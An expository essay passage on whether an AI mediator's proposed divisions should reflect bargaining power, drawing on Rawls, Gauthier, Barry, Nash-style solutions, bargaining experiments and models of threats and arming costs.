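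In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls made the ignorance explicit. He imagined people in an *original position*, choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, wealth, talents or religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains the point of the veil by comparing Rawls with John Locke, whose contracting parties know who they are. Under Locke's contract, women and men without enough property could rationally sign away their political rights, because they want the benefits of political society and the rich can hold out for favourable terms. Nobody can bargain like this behind the veil, because nobody knows what threats they could make.

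Rawls needs a further argument to get from the veil to priority for the worst-off. Nobody behind the veil can win special advantages, so equal shares are the natural first proposal. The parties would then allow an inequality that leaves everyone better off than equality would, for instance because higher pay for some jobs draws out more effort. The 1958 paper stops roughly there. *A Theory of Justice* adds the *difference principle*, which allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls argued that people who choose once and for all, without knowing their chances of ending up in any given position, should look first at the worst position they might occupy.

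John Harsanyi, an economist who had used a similar device in the 1950s, concluded instead that the chooser would assume an equal chance of turning out to be anyone, and so pick the arrangement with the highest average utility. In the last section's example of A and B dividing $100, this rule would give $25 to B, whose satisfaction levels off quickly, compared with $38.2 under the maximin rule. Neither figure changes with A's fallback, so the veil removes threat advantage under both rules. But how much it helps the worst-off depends on how people should choose under uncertainty.

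### What desperate people accept

*Bargaining and Compromise* (Luban, 1985) uses a well-known example that is closer to an ordinary negotiation. Rich and Poor can have $1,000 if they agree on how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away. Rich can afford to lose the money and Poor needs it, so Poor accepts.

Luban points out that this negotiation succeeds by some common tests. It produced an agreement, and it may even have satisfied the two equally, if $100 means as much to Poor as $900 does to Rich. If equality matters most, they should have split the money evenly, and if need matters most, Poor might have received $950. Luban thinks most of us would find the actual result outrageous.

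Nash called his solution a "fair bargain". Luban replies that the parties' starting situation may itself be unfair, and cites Amartya Sen (*Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, 1970) among the critics. Sen's example was a labour market with unemployment, where workers may agree to terrible wages because they would starve without a contract. A bargaining theory might predict those wages accurately, but that would not show that they are acceptable.

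Luban considers defining a fair outcome as the average result that equally skilled negotiators would reach. On that definition, a settlement that matched what a fair court would award could count as unfair, because the side with the weaker legal case might have had the stronger bargaining position. Luban questions whether such a definition describes fairness at all. This is a serious objection to an AI mediator that forecasts the settlement and then presents it as fair.

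Consent is better evidence that a deal is fair when the person consenting had a tolerable alternative, and bargaining power depends largely on who has one. This weakens the argument that the $900/$100 deal is fair because Poor could have refused it and people who negotiate arguably accept the risks, as poker players do. Luban discusses a version of this argument about lawsuits, in which the parties give up the protections of a trial when they choose to negotiate. But a trial may be so slow and expensive that one side has no real choice about negotiating.

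### Justice as mutual advantage

Brian Barry's *Theories of Justice*, which begins with problems of fair division, sorts accounts of justice into two families. On one account, justice consists of limits on self-interest that work to everyone's advantage. The other connects justice with impartiality, so rules have to be acceptable from a standpoint that favours no one's particular interests.

On the first account, bargaining power matters because it affects what counts as an advantage for each person. The fullest modern defence is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier wanted to show that people who care only about their own ends still have reason to be moral. Such people have reason to keep a rule only if they do better with it than without it. Since they know their talents and resources, the fact that they would have chosen a rule without that knowledge gives them no reason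 to keep it.

Gauthier gave the following argument for keeping agreements. Suppose two people get 2 each if both keep a promise and 1 each if both break it, while someone who breaks a promise that the other keeps gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each person does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, so two purely calculating people end up with 1 each. But if people can usually tell who is disposed to keep promises, those with that disposition will cooperate only with each other. A purely calculating person will then seldom get the 3, and will do worse than they do. Gauthier called people with this conditional disposition *constrained maximisers*.

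The terms must also be ones a rational bargainer would agree to, so Gauthier proposed the rule of *minimax relative concession*. Each party first claims the most it could get without pushing the other below its starting point. The two claims are incompatible, so the parties must give something up. Under the rule, they measure each concession as a fraction of what that party stood to gain, and choose the agreement whose largest concession is as small as possible. Koons (1994) describes the same idea as making the smallest relative benefit as large as possible. With two parties, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

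In case 1 the rule therefore gives 65/35, and each party gives up half of its possible gain. If the whole 100 were divided equally, the retailer would give up 80% of its possible gain and the supplier only 20%. On this view, the retailer could fairly ask why it should concede four times as much when both parties are equally rational and the deal requires both.

Barry thought that any theory that bases justice on mutual advantage would undermine itself. As Cross (2001) explains in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, Barry required a theory of justice to connect its account of just rules with a motive for obeying them. But a self-interested person who has signed a mutually advantageous agreement will soon look for ways to break it without getting caught. Gauthier replied that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Jonathan Wolff added that cheating threatens the agreement only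 if it spreads, and whether it does is a question of fact. Cross finds it strange to decide whether something is justice by asking whether it works. Cross also objects, more simply, that justice is meant to overcome self-interest, while such a theory only organises it more efficiently.

In Barry's own proposal, the parties still know who they are. They look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and any inequality must be justifiable to the person who gets least. Richard Arneson objected that this amounts to telling people to follow the rules with the best moral reasons behind them, which tells them little they didn't know. The objection has some force in the retailer's case. The supplier could surely reject terms that the retailer won by threatening to have it shut out of the markets. But the two sides disagree about whether the supplier could also reject a 65/35 split when the retailer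 merely has another brand to sell.

### Taking coercion out of the starting point

Gauthier defended only some of what bargaining power can win. In his theory, the starting point for the bargain must satisfy a condition that he adapted from Locke and called the *proviso*. Under it, a person may not gain by making others worse off than they would have been, roughly, in that person's absence. The bargain starts from a position that meets this condition, rather than from the damage the parties could do to each other or the result of a free-for-all. Gauthier's reason was that the victims of coercion will keep an agreement that rewards it only while the coercion lasts.

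The proviso deals with the clearest cases, such as the retailer's threat to shut the supplier out of the markets. It cancels that threat, so the proposal stays at 65/35. In a study Luban reports, hundreds of lawyers received a negotiation problem in which one side learns that the other side's clients are illegal immigrants. Many used the threat of deportation to get a better settlement. Gauthier's baseline would presumably exclude that threat too.

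The proviso is harder to justify to a purely self-interested bargainer. If the retailer can close the markets to the supplier without losing anything, it has no obvious reason to behave as though it couldn't. Gauthier answered that people who keep fair agreements will refuse to deal with those who prey on others. This may restrain a retailer that depends on many suppliers who talk to one another, but it does much less to restrain a party powerful enough to do without their goodwill, whose threats most need restraining. The proviso looks more like an impartial moral premise that Gauthier needed at the start than something that follows from self-interest.

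Unearned advantages can enter the bargain even with the proviso. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, warns that bargaining will carry any unfairness in the initial position into the outcome. The retailer's other brand may be worth 40 because the retailer's owner inherited a shop on the best street in town. Nobody coerced the supplier, so the 40 stays in the baseline, and the retailer gets 65. But the owner did not earn the inheritance, just as Matthew did not earn his tolerance for noise.

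Rich and Poor show that the problem can remain even when the baseline gives neither party an advantage. Both get nothing if they disagree, and we can assume Rich acquired their wealth honestly. If their utilities have the same shapes as A's and B's in the last section, minimax relative concession gives Poor $382 of the $1,000. If Poor is needier, so that Poor's utility rises with the fourth root of the money, Poor gets $276. This is far more than $100, but greater need still lowers Poor's share.

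It isn't clear what the proviso requires for the musicians. Each man would play undisturbed every evening if the other's flat were empty, and no division of the evenings can match that for both. If the baseline is instead silence, since neither man then inflicts noise on the other, minimax relative concession gives Luke 44% of the evenings, up from 36% when the baseline was both men playing at once. Luke still gets fewer than half because he enjoys Matthew's trumpet more than Matthew enjoys his piano, and he would get more evenings if he enjoyed the trumpet less.

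Some of these remaining differences have a principled defence. Heath (2006), in *On the Scope of Egalitarian Justice*, finds an ambiguity in Rousseau's claim that the social contract makes unequal people equal. On a narrower view, the contract leaves people with whatever unequal amounts they can get through their own endowments and adds equal gains from cooperation. On a wider view, it also makes up for the natural inequalities. Heath thinks the narrower view avoids difficulties that the wider one faces. In case 1, the narrower view leads to 65/35 and the wider one to 50/50. On the narrower view, the supplier has no claim to a share of the retailer's 40, because the two parties did not produce it together.

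### Who has to prove what?

Rawls's remark about threats still needs an argument, even if it sounds right. Wages, prices and treaties all reflect bargaining power, and most people do not regard every such bargain as unjust. Moreover, if the purpose of morality is to resolve conflicts to everyone's advantage, it seems that it must reflect bargaining power, because otherwise the strong would not benefit from it. On this reasoning, anyone who says that morality benefits everyone and also cancels differences in power must explain how it can do both.

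But the musicians' case shows that mutual advantage requires much less than this. Any division of the evenings benefits both of them, since Luke gets at least 9 and Matthew at least 4, compared with 0 and 2 if both play. An equal division would be worth 13.5 to Luke and 11 to Matthew. The requirement that everyone gain therefore cannot explain why Matthew should have 26 evenings and Luke 17. Justifying that split takes a further premise, such as Braithwaite's that both should gain equally compared with both playing, and that premise needs its own defence.

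In case 2, mutual advantage rules out an equal split because the retailer would do better elsewhere. This explains why the retailer should get at least 60, but not why it should get the 75 it would get from splitting the surplus.

### Do Rawls's principles apply to a private bargain?

A defender of power-sensitive rules might accept everything Rawls said about justice but deny that it applies to a retailer and a supplier. Rawls's principles are for what he called the *basic structure* of society: the constitution, the legal system, the rules of property and contract, the economy and the family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he focused on these institutions because no society can do without them and they profoundly influence people's characters and prospects. The encyclopedia also notes that what makes an agreement fair depends on its purpose. For example, a job applicant's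 skills and experience are relevant to a fair employment contract but not to choosing a constitution.

Rawls made a similar distinction in 1958. He was discussing the justice of *practices*, meaning activities with rules and roles, such as games, trials and markets, and he thought it a mistake to require each transaction to be just when viewed in isolation. If the tax system, labour law and schools are fair, the retailer may be entitled to whatever it can get by honest dealing within them. A mediator who corrected for wealth would redistribute money only from those rich people who happened to have a dispute.

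This defence depends on society's institutions being fair. A society in which people are poor enough to take $100 out of $1,000 may well have failed Rawls's test already, in which case nobody can appeal to fair institutions to justify Rich's offer. The defence doesn't justify threat advantage either. Rawls's footnote was about two neighbours, not a constitution, and he still thought Braithwaite had misunderstood fairness, though he didn't say how many evenings Luke should have. One can consistently reject threats as a basis for private bargains without demanding that every private bargain favour the worse-off party.

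An AI mediator complicates the distinction, because a system that applies one rule to thousands of disputes is something like a practice. People could ask which rule they would want it to follow if they did not know which side of a dispute they would be on. In case 2, the retailer would refuse 50/50, leaving the parties with 60 and 10. The alternatives are 75/25, from splitting the surplus, and 60/40, from equal division with the participation condition. Someone who looked first at the worst position, as Rawls recommended, would choose 60/40. Harsanyi's chooser, who compares averages, would be indifferent between the two if only the amount of money mattered, since both average 50. If each extra dollar mattered less than the one before, that chooser would also pick 60/40.

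## Will the stronger party accept a proposal that ignores its power?

The retailer knows which side it is on, unlike someone choosing a rule behind the veil of ignorance. In case 2 it will reject any split more equal than 60/40, but in case 1 it would still gain from 50/50.

### How close to equal can the mediator go?

Proposing 60/40 in case 2 is risky. The retailer gets exactly what it could earn elsewhere, so a small error in the mediator's estimate could lead it to refuse. Suppose the mediator knows only that the other brand would earn the retailer between 55 and 65, with every value equally likely. The retailer then accepts 60/40 half the time. The supplier gets 40 with a deal and 10 without one, so it averages 25. If the mediator proposes 65/35 instead, the retailer always accepts and the supplier gets 35. Even a mediator trying only to maximize the supplier's earnings should therefore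 offer the retailer more than its estimated fallback.

The retailer may also reject a draft that beats its fallback if it can keep haggling. In case 1, a retailer that expects to end up with 60 will turn down 50/50 unless further talks would cost it more than 10. A power-blind figure therefore has a better chance as a take-it-or-leave-it proposal than as a first draft, at least if the parties believe it is final.

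### Costly refusals, courts and paying customers

A party's fallback is worth what remains after the cost of reaching it. If switching brands would cost the retailer 12 in legal fees and lost sales, its fallback is worth 48 rather than 60, and it would accept 50/50 in case 2. A retailer describing its alternatives to a mediator has an obvious reason to leave out such costs.

But refusing usually hurts the weaker party too. Suppose it lowers each side's fallback by 10. In case 2, the range of acceptable shares for the retailer then widens from 60–90 to 50–100. The retailer would barely accept an equal split, but the supplier would also barely accept a deal that gives the retailer everything. The mediator can choose from more deals and the supplier has less protection, so the mediator's rule matters more. Equal division would now give the supplier 50 instead of 40. Splitting the surplus would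 still give it 25, because both fallbacks have dropped by the same amount.

A court that orders mediation can make the parties attend, but they can still refuse to settle. The main difference from a business negotiation is the fallback, since a company facing a lawsuit cannot take its business elsewhere and faces a trial if it doesn't settle. Suppose a claimant has a 60% chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $20,000 that it could not recover. The claimant can expect to gain $40,000 from a trial and the company can expect to lose $80,000, so both would do better with any settlement between those figures. A proposal to pay half the claim, $50,000, falls within that range. But if the claimant's chance of winning were 90%, a trial would be worth $70,000 to the claimant, who would refuse half. The claimant would also have good reason to call that proposal unfair, because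 the fallbacks in a lawsuit partly reflect who is legally in the right, and a rule that ignores the fallbacks leaves this out.

If the judge can also penalise a party for rejecting a reasonable proposal, the mediator's proposal begins to work like a judgment. The stronger party may then accept a proposal that ignores its power when it would otherwise have refused, so its acceptance is weaker evidence that the proposal suits it.

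The stronger party can also exercise its power earlier, by choosing the mediator. In case 1 the retailer would accept 50/50 if that were the only offer available. But if one vendor's AI mediator divides the whole 100 equally and another's splits the surplus, a retailer that is paying for the service will buy the second and collect 65. The supplier must also agree to the mediation, but that gives it little protection if it cannot afford to lose the retailer. Vendors that sell to large firms therefore probably have a commercial reason to offer mediators that reflect bargaining power, even for disputes where the large firm would have accepted an equal split.

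This pressure is weaker if the two firms choose the mediator when they sign their first contract, before either knows who will have the better alternative in a later dispute. The retailer might then accept equal division as insurance against being the weaker party.

### How hard do people press their advantage?

The calculations so far assume the retailer wants as much money as it can get. In experiments, people with the better fallback usually settle for less than the theory predicts.

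In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people divide a sum of money with a series of different opponents. Each round, the experimenters randomly drew new fallbacks, the amounts the players would get without a deal, and both players knew the total and both fallbacks. If players split the surplus equally, a player gets 50 pence more for each extra pound of their own fallback and 50 pence less for each extra pound of their opponent's. People responded only about half as much as this, in both early and late rounds.

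The fallbacks ranged from 5% to 45% of the total, so an equal split was always better for both players than no deal. The fallbacks in Case 1 are also in that range. If the retailer and the supplier behaved like these players, they would settle on about 57.5/42.5 instead of 65/35.

The response depended on the procedure. In one version, each player made a single demand without seeing the other's, and both got their fallbacks if the demands together exceeded the total. In the other, they could exchange offers freely until time ran out. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), a follow-up by the same economists, puts the earlier response at about 40% of the predicted level with single demands and 60% with free offers. In case 1, that would mean splits of 56/44 and 59/41.

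So an AI mediator that splits the surplus may give the stronger party more than it would have won by haggling, and 65/35 is probably a poor forecast of the settlement in case 1.

For the follow-up, Anbarci and Feltovich recruited 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen, mostly students, and had them earn their fallbacks. Before bargaining over £10, each player spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence per string. One player in each pair got shorter strings, but the experimenters did not tell the players this. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player earned a fallback of more than £5. Like the retailer in case 2, that player would have lost money by agreeing to an equal split.

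The table shows how strongly the agreed shares responded to the two fallbacks, as a percentage of the predicted response.

| Procedure | Neither fallback above half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| One demand each | 25% | 72% |
| Free exchange of offers | 68% | 87% |

When neither side's fallback was worth more than half, 42% of the agreements reached through free offers were equal splits, as were 54% of those reached through single demands. When an equal split would have left one side worse off than its fallback, these figures fell to 8% and 5%. The participation condition seems to predict fairly well when people give up on equal division. Many people with the better fallback accept half as long as their fallback is worth no more than that.

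With free offers and one large fallback, the response was close enough to 100% that chance could explain the gap. But we can't infer from this whether the retailer in case 2 would get 75 or 60, because the percentages in the table combine the effects of both players' fallbacks. If the players split the surplus, each fallback has an effect of one half. If the supplier merely matches the retailer's other offer, the retailer's fallback has an effect of one and the supplier's has none. The effects add up to one under both divisions, so a 100% response is consistent with either.

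### Why do they settle for less?

One explanation is that people care about what the other side gets. In the 2013 study, Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion could not account for the weak response under standard theory, but a simple model of concern for others could account for the main results. Another explanation is that an equal split is an obvious choice when both sides fear asking for too much. This seems to explain a good deal, because players who made one blind demand reached agreement less often than those who could exchange offers (62% of the time compared with 80%) and stayed closer to equal splits.

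An exactly equal split also seems to have a special appeal. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 2001 experiment in which Güth and colleagues let people either demand 85% of a sum or make one other proposal. People chose the 85% demand less often when the alternative was exactly 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. This should help a mediator that proposes 50/50 in case 1, but may not help one that proposes 60/40 in case 2.

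The explanation matters because a mediator that proposes a figure gives both sides a new figure they could agree on. If the retailer was settling for 57.5 only because it feared a breakdown, a draft of 65/35 might remove that fear and get it the full 65. But the retailer might see 65/35 as greedy if it thought 57.5 was fair.

Some people accept less than their fallback. In experiments Hoffman and Spitzer published in 1982, one player's fallback was worth about 80% of the total, and a substantial number of pairs still split the money equally. The players bargained face to face and signed a joint record of the agreement, which may have made it embarrassing to insist on more. An AI mediator working in writing, perhaps with people who never meet each other, would remove much of that embarrassment.

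None of this shows how much a firm would give up for an equal split. A student who takes 57.5% of £10 instead of 65% gives up 75 pence. The retailer in case 1 would give up $7,500 a year, and its negotiator may have to explain this to a manager. The 2013 results held up when the experimenters changed the stakes moderately, but those stakes were still far smaller than those in a supply contract. The players also knew each other's true fallbacks and could not worsen them, so the experiments provide evidence about walk-away power but almost none about threats.

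### What would an impartial judge propose?

A bargainer may accept half because they think it is fair or because they are afraid of losing the deal. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, De Clippel and Rozen (2022) removed the second motive by asking people with nothing at stake to divide money among three others.

In one version, three musicians can earn $900 as a trio. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 could earn $600, and 2 and 3 could earn $400. None of them can perform alone. An equal split gives them $300 each, even though musician 1 is the hardest to replace.

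The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives each person their average contribution to the group. Imagine the musicians arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each with the increase in what the people present can earn. The first musician adds nothing when arriving first, $800 when joining only the second, $600 when joining only the third, and $500 when completing the trio. There are six possible orders. The first musician arrives first in two of them and last in another two, so the average is

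(0 + 0 + 800 + 600 + 500 + 500)/6 = $400.

The same calculation gives the second musician $300 and the third $200.

On average, the judges gave the three musicians $374, $296 and $231. A mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value described the average choices well across the seven sets of figures that de Clippel and Rozen tested. The Shapley value had a weight of 61% in the stories about musicians and 37% when the judges divided real money among three people in the room.

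The economists analysed the choices of 274 judges, after excluding 12 who had divided the money unequally among three people in identical positions. Some judges divided money among recipients who had earned their positions in a quiz, and others among recipients who had been assigned the same positions at random. The weight on the Shapley value was 37% in both groups, so whether people had earned their bargaining power seemed not to matter. But the judges never saw how hard the quiz was and may have treated its results as luck.

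With two parties, the Shapley value is the same as splitting the surplus. In case 1 the retailer adds 40 if it arrives first and 90 if it arrives second, because the supplier could earn 10 alone. The average is 65. Applying the weights from the experiment would give the retailer between 55.5 and 59, close to what bargainers seem to agree on themselves. This comparison is only suggestive because nobody in the experiment could earn anything alone, while in case 1 the retailer's power comes entirely from what it can earn without the supplier.

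In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, D'Eon and Larson (2020) asked online workers to divide 60 gold pieces among three characters in a video game, and varied what each character could earn alone. After removing careless answers, they had 75 workers in one experiment and 74 in another.

Some of the games had the same Shapley value but differed in what individuals and pairs could earn. In one, the first character could earn 40 alone, the others could earn 10 each, and any pair could earn 60. In another, nobody could earn anything alone, but pairs that included the first character earned 45 and the remaining pair earned 15. The Shapley value is 30/15/15 in both. The judges' divisions were more unequal in the first game, where 14 of the 75 judges gave the characters close to 40/10/10.

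In the second experiment, d'Eon and Larson made the earnings from working alone misleading. In one game, the first character could earn 2 alone and the other two could earn nothing, but the second and third earned slightly more as a pair than the first and third did. The first two characters had the same Shapley value, but the judges who departed from an equal split tended to favour the first, so they were clearly not using a mixture of equal division and the Shapley value.

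The two studies are compatible, because De Clippel and Rozen set everyone's solo earnings to zero to keep the problem simple, so their judges could not have given those earnings extra weight. The judges in the other study may have done so because they thought people are entitled to what they could have earned alone, which would support a power-sensitive rule in the retailer's case. But they may also have used solo earnings because they were the easiest number to understand, since working out someone's contribution to every possible group takes effort. The judges favoured a character who could earn just 2 out of 60 alone, which suggests they were taking a shortcut more than applying a principle. The setting may have mattered too, as one participant remarked that players of such games usually share the loot equally.

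In both studies, judges also gave money to people who contributed nothing. When two recipients could earn $60 together and the third added nothing to any group, de Clippel and Rozen's judges gave the third $11 to $13 of the real money. In d'Eon and Larson's comparable games, judges gave such a person nothing in only 11% of divisions. In d'Eon and Larson's experiments, 25 of the 75 judges and 19 of the 74 ignored bargaining power altogether and chose an equal split every time.

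A proposal that an impartial judge considers fair may still fail. In one of the games that de Clippel and Rozen tested, the first recipient could earn $40 with either of the others, and all three together could also earn only $40. If the three had negotiated, the other two might have undercut each other until the first kept nearly everything. The judges gave the first recipient about $18 and the others about $11 each. But the first recipient and either of the others could have earned $40 without the third, compared with the roughly $29 the judges gave the two of them. With three or more parties, the mediator has to consider what any group of them could do without the rest.

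### Agreeing on the rule in advance

Perhaps the stronger party would accept a proposal that ignores its power if it had agreed to ignoring power as a rule before knowing that it would be the stronger party. Two experiments from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) provide relevant evidence about people's preferences for rules, but both predate the current generation of AI mediators and don't show what today's systems can do.

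*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested Rawls's idea that people would choose to favour the worst-off if they did not know their own position. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four harvesting trees, and some members had much better fields than others. The other three members were computer programs, although participants in most of the studies thought these members were human. An AI assistant could either help those with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before learning which field they would get, and others chose afterwards.

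In the first four studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high among people who did not know their position. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results, and found no significant effect. The effect may depend on telling people in words whom a rule is meant to help.

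The participants then got a new position at random and said which principle they would want for another round. This comes closer to the retailer's situation, because some of those who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field and would lose under that principle. In the second study, 66% of such people kept their choice if they had originally made it without knowing their position, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start.

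A firm shouldn't expect the same loyalty from its trading partners. The second round was hypothetical, and the largest bonus from the harvest was £1.50. Participants could choose between only two principles, neither of them equal division. Those with a good field kept their own harvest whatever the assistant did, and gave up only its extra help. In case 2, a retailer that kept to an equal split would earn less than it could by leaving.

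In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people leave a rule by voting for a rival. In each round of their game, four players divided their coins between a common fund and their own holdings. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. One player started each round with 10 coins and the other three with between 2 and 10 each. The researchers used simulated players that imitated real ones to train an AI system to design a rule that would win votes. New groups of people then tried the AI's rule and a rival before voting on which to use again.

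The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against equal division of the fund and 61% against paying players in proportion to the coins they put in. The rule that came closest to it, with 45.5% of the votes, paid players according to the fraction of their own coins that they contributed. When starting wealth was most unequal, the votes for these two rules did not reliably differ. In another test, Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players to divide the fund themselves, and 63% of voters preferred the AI's rule to these human referees.

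The AI's rule also paid people broadly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so it largely disregarded the advantage of starting rich. It gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

The richest player could always keep the 10 coins, which limited how much any rule could redistribute. Suppose the other three players have 2 coins each and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6, and a rule that pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute gives each player 6.4. The rich player, who put in 10, loses 3.6, and would break even only if the others had at least 5 coins each. In the experiments, when the others had much less than the richest player, this rule led the poorer players to contribute more over time, but not the richest.

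Koster and colleagues also trained an AI system on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. When players started with unequal wealth, it designed a rule that paid mainly the three poorer players, who had enough votes to keep it. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone, including the poorer players, ended up with less. This rule got 43% of the vote against the first AI's rule.

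Later research has addressed other problems. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI system to hand out resources to people who could give something back or keep everything. The study shares several authors with the earlier work and extends it to a different game, but it does not repeat the vote.

A vote is also an easier test than mediation, because three poorer players can outvote a rich one, while a mediator needs the stronger party to agree.

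## Does reflecting power entrench it and reward those who build it?

Parties who know how a mediator divides things can try to change their fallbacks before it arrives, though the discussion so far has treated those fallbacks as fixed. If a better fallback brings a better deal, a party has a reason to spend money on improving its own fallback or damaging the other side's. A party that gets a better deal this year may also have a better fallback next year.

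### Choosing a threat

Nash's 1950 paper took the parties' fallbacks as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) added an earlier stage in which each party announces what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then settle on the Nash solution. Each party therefore picks the threat that leads to its best settlement, even if it would rather carry out a different one.

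Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give the example of two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. Each day the beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they go to the same place. They earn the most in total, $680, if the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Splitting the extra $280 from cooperating equally gives them $440 and $240, so the first vendor pays the second $160 a day to stay at the airport.

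As with the retailer and the supplier, the split depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so a party gains from a threat that would hurt the other side more than itself. Suppose the second vendor could start a rumour that hot dogs are unsafe, which would leave both vendors with no customers. Their disagreement payoffs would then be equal, and each would get $340. The second vendor would gain $100 a day from being able to spread the rumour, without having to spread it.

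Kalai and Kalai think it natural for an arbiter to reward people for revealing more options, or at least not to punish them, because extra options can increase the total. The rumour adds nothing to the total, but the formula rewards it.

Threats work only if the other side believes them. A vendor whose demand has just failed would rather sell hot dogs than carry out a threat to ruin the trade. Nash assumed that the parties were bound to carry out their threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. A retailer with hundreds of suppliers might also carry out a threat against one of them to make the others believe its threats.

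### Paying for a threat

Threats in Nash's model cost nothing unless someone carries them out. In practice, a party usually has to pay for weapons or lawyers before the talks begin. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, uses a simple model of this. Two sides claim the same prize, and each decides how much to spend on preparing to fight for it. If they fought, each side's chance of winning would equal its share of the total spending. They settle instead, under a rule that gives some weight, γ, to these chances and the rest to an equal split. If the sides spend *a* and *b*, the first side's share is

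γ × *a*/(*a* + *b*) + (1 − γ) × ½.

Each side keeps spending until its last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. Both sides face the same calculation, so each spends γ/4 of the prize. For a prize of $100,000:

| Weight on fighting strength (γ) | Each side spends | Each side keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| ½ | $12,500 | $37,500 |
| 0 | $0 | $50,000 |

Both sides get half the prize in every row, so the spending gains them nothing.

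Splitting the surplus is one of these rules, with γ equal to the fraction of the prize that would survive a fight. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, γ is 0.8 and each side spends $20,000. In this model, they would spend the same amount if they expected to fight. The settlement saves the $20,000 that fighting would destroy, but none of the $40,000 the two sides spend preparing to fight.

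Skaperdas points out that the same reasoning applies to lawsuits. If an AI mediator forecasts the trial and divides the disputed money according to each side's chance of winning, γ equals 1 and each side spends $25,000 on lawyers. If a trial were certain and used up a fifth of the money, each side would spend $20,000. The comparison with weapons is imperfect, though, because a lawyer's research may help show who is in the right, and a mediator that ignored the research would give lawyers less reason to do it.

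The last row of the table also depends on both sides accepting an equal split. If one side spends nothing, the other can win the whole prize by spending one dollar. That side would rather fight than accept half, unless fighting would destroy at least half of the prize. A mediator who can't impose a settlement therefore can't always remove the incentive to arm.

The participation condition has a similar effect on the retailer. In case 1, if the retailer raises its fallback from 40 to 45, it gains nothing under equal division with this condition, but it gains 2.5 if the surplus is split. But in case 2, where its fallback is already 60, each extra dollar of fallback brings it a full dollar under equal division with the condition and only half a dollar if the surplus is split. A very strong party can therefore have more reason to improve its own alternatives under the power-blind rule. It has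 less reason to harm the supplier under that rule, because lowering the supplier's fallback brings it nothing.

### Which formula leads to the most guns?

When only money matters, the standard bargaining solutions give the same division, so they also lead to the same spending. To compare them, Anbarci and colleagues built a model in which they differ:

1. Two parties claim the same land. Each has workers who can either farm or make guns.
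2. Both parties choose how many guns to make. They cannot enforce an agreement to make fewer, and they cannot turn guns back into farm work.
3. If they fail to agree, they fight, and the winner takes all the disputed land. Each extra gun improves its owner's chance of winning and worsens the other side's fallback, but it also reduces the owner's harvest.
4. Each extra acre adds less to the harvest than the one before, so both would rather have a certain share than gamble on all or nothing. They divide the land by a rule that both knew when they chose their guns.

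If the parties are identical, each ends up with half the land under any of these rules. Making a gun also means giving up the same amount of harvest under each rule. The rules differ in how much extra land one more gun would bring if the other side did not respond.

A party gains the most land from a gun under the equal-gains rule, which is the most sensitive to what each party would get without a deal. The gun also shrinks the surplus from a deal, but both parties share that loss.

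Under equal sacrifice, a gun helps its owner only by worsening the other side's best acceptable outcome. The other side holds most of the land in that outcome, so giving up one more acre hurts it little. The gun also worsens its owner's best outcome by taking a worker off the farm. Both effects weaken the incentive to build guns. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, that incentive is a weighted average of the incentives under the other two rules.

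A simple version of the model gives a sense of the size of these effects. Suppose that the disputed land is all the land there is, the harvest is the square root of land times farm workers, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the guns. The model then gives these results:

| Rule | Workers making guns | Harvest, compared with no guns |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 45% | 74% |
| Nash | 35% | 80% |
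| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35% | 81% |
| Equal sacrifice | 27% | 86% |

Both parties would be better off if they knew that the mediator would use equal sacrifice.

This ranking is less reliable for unequal parties, and inequality is what makes the choice of rule controversial. Anbarci and colleagues could not solve that case with algebra, so they ran simulations. Equal sacrifice remained the best rule for both sides unless the parties were very different, in which case there was sometimes no rule that both preferred. For example, the stronger party might prefer a wasteful rule that gives it 70% of a harvest of 80 to a frugal one that gives it 55% of a harvest of 100, because it would get 56 instead of 55. The weaker party would then get 24 instead of 45. Equal gains and Kalai–Smorodinsky were never the best rule for both, but a mediator between very unequal parties cannot choose a rule just by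 finding the one that wastes least.

### When the parties need each other

Arming is less attractive if each party profits from the other's prosperity. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's trade model, war over the resource would end trade between the two countries.

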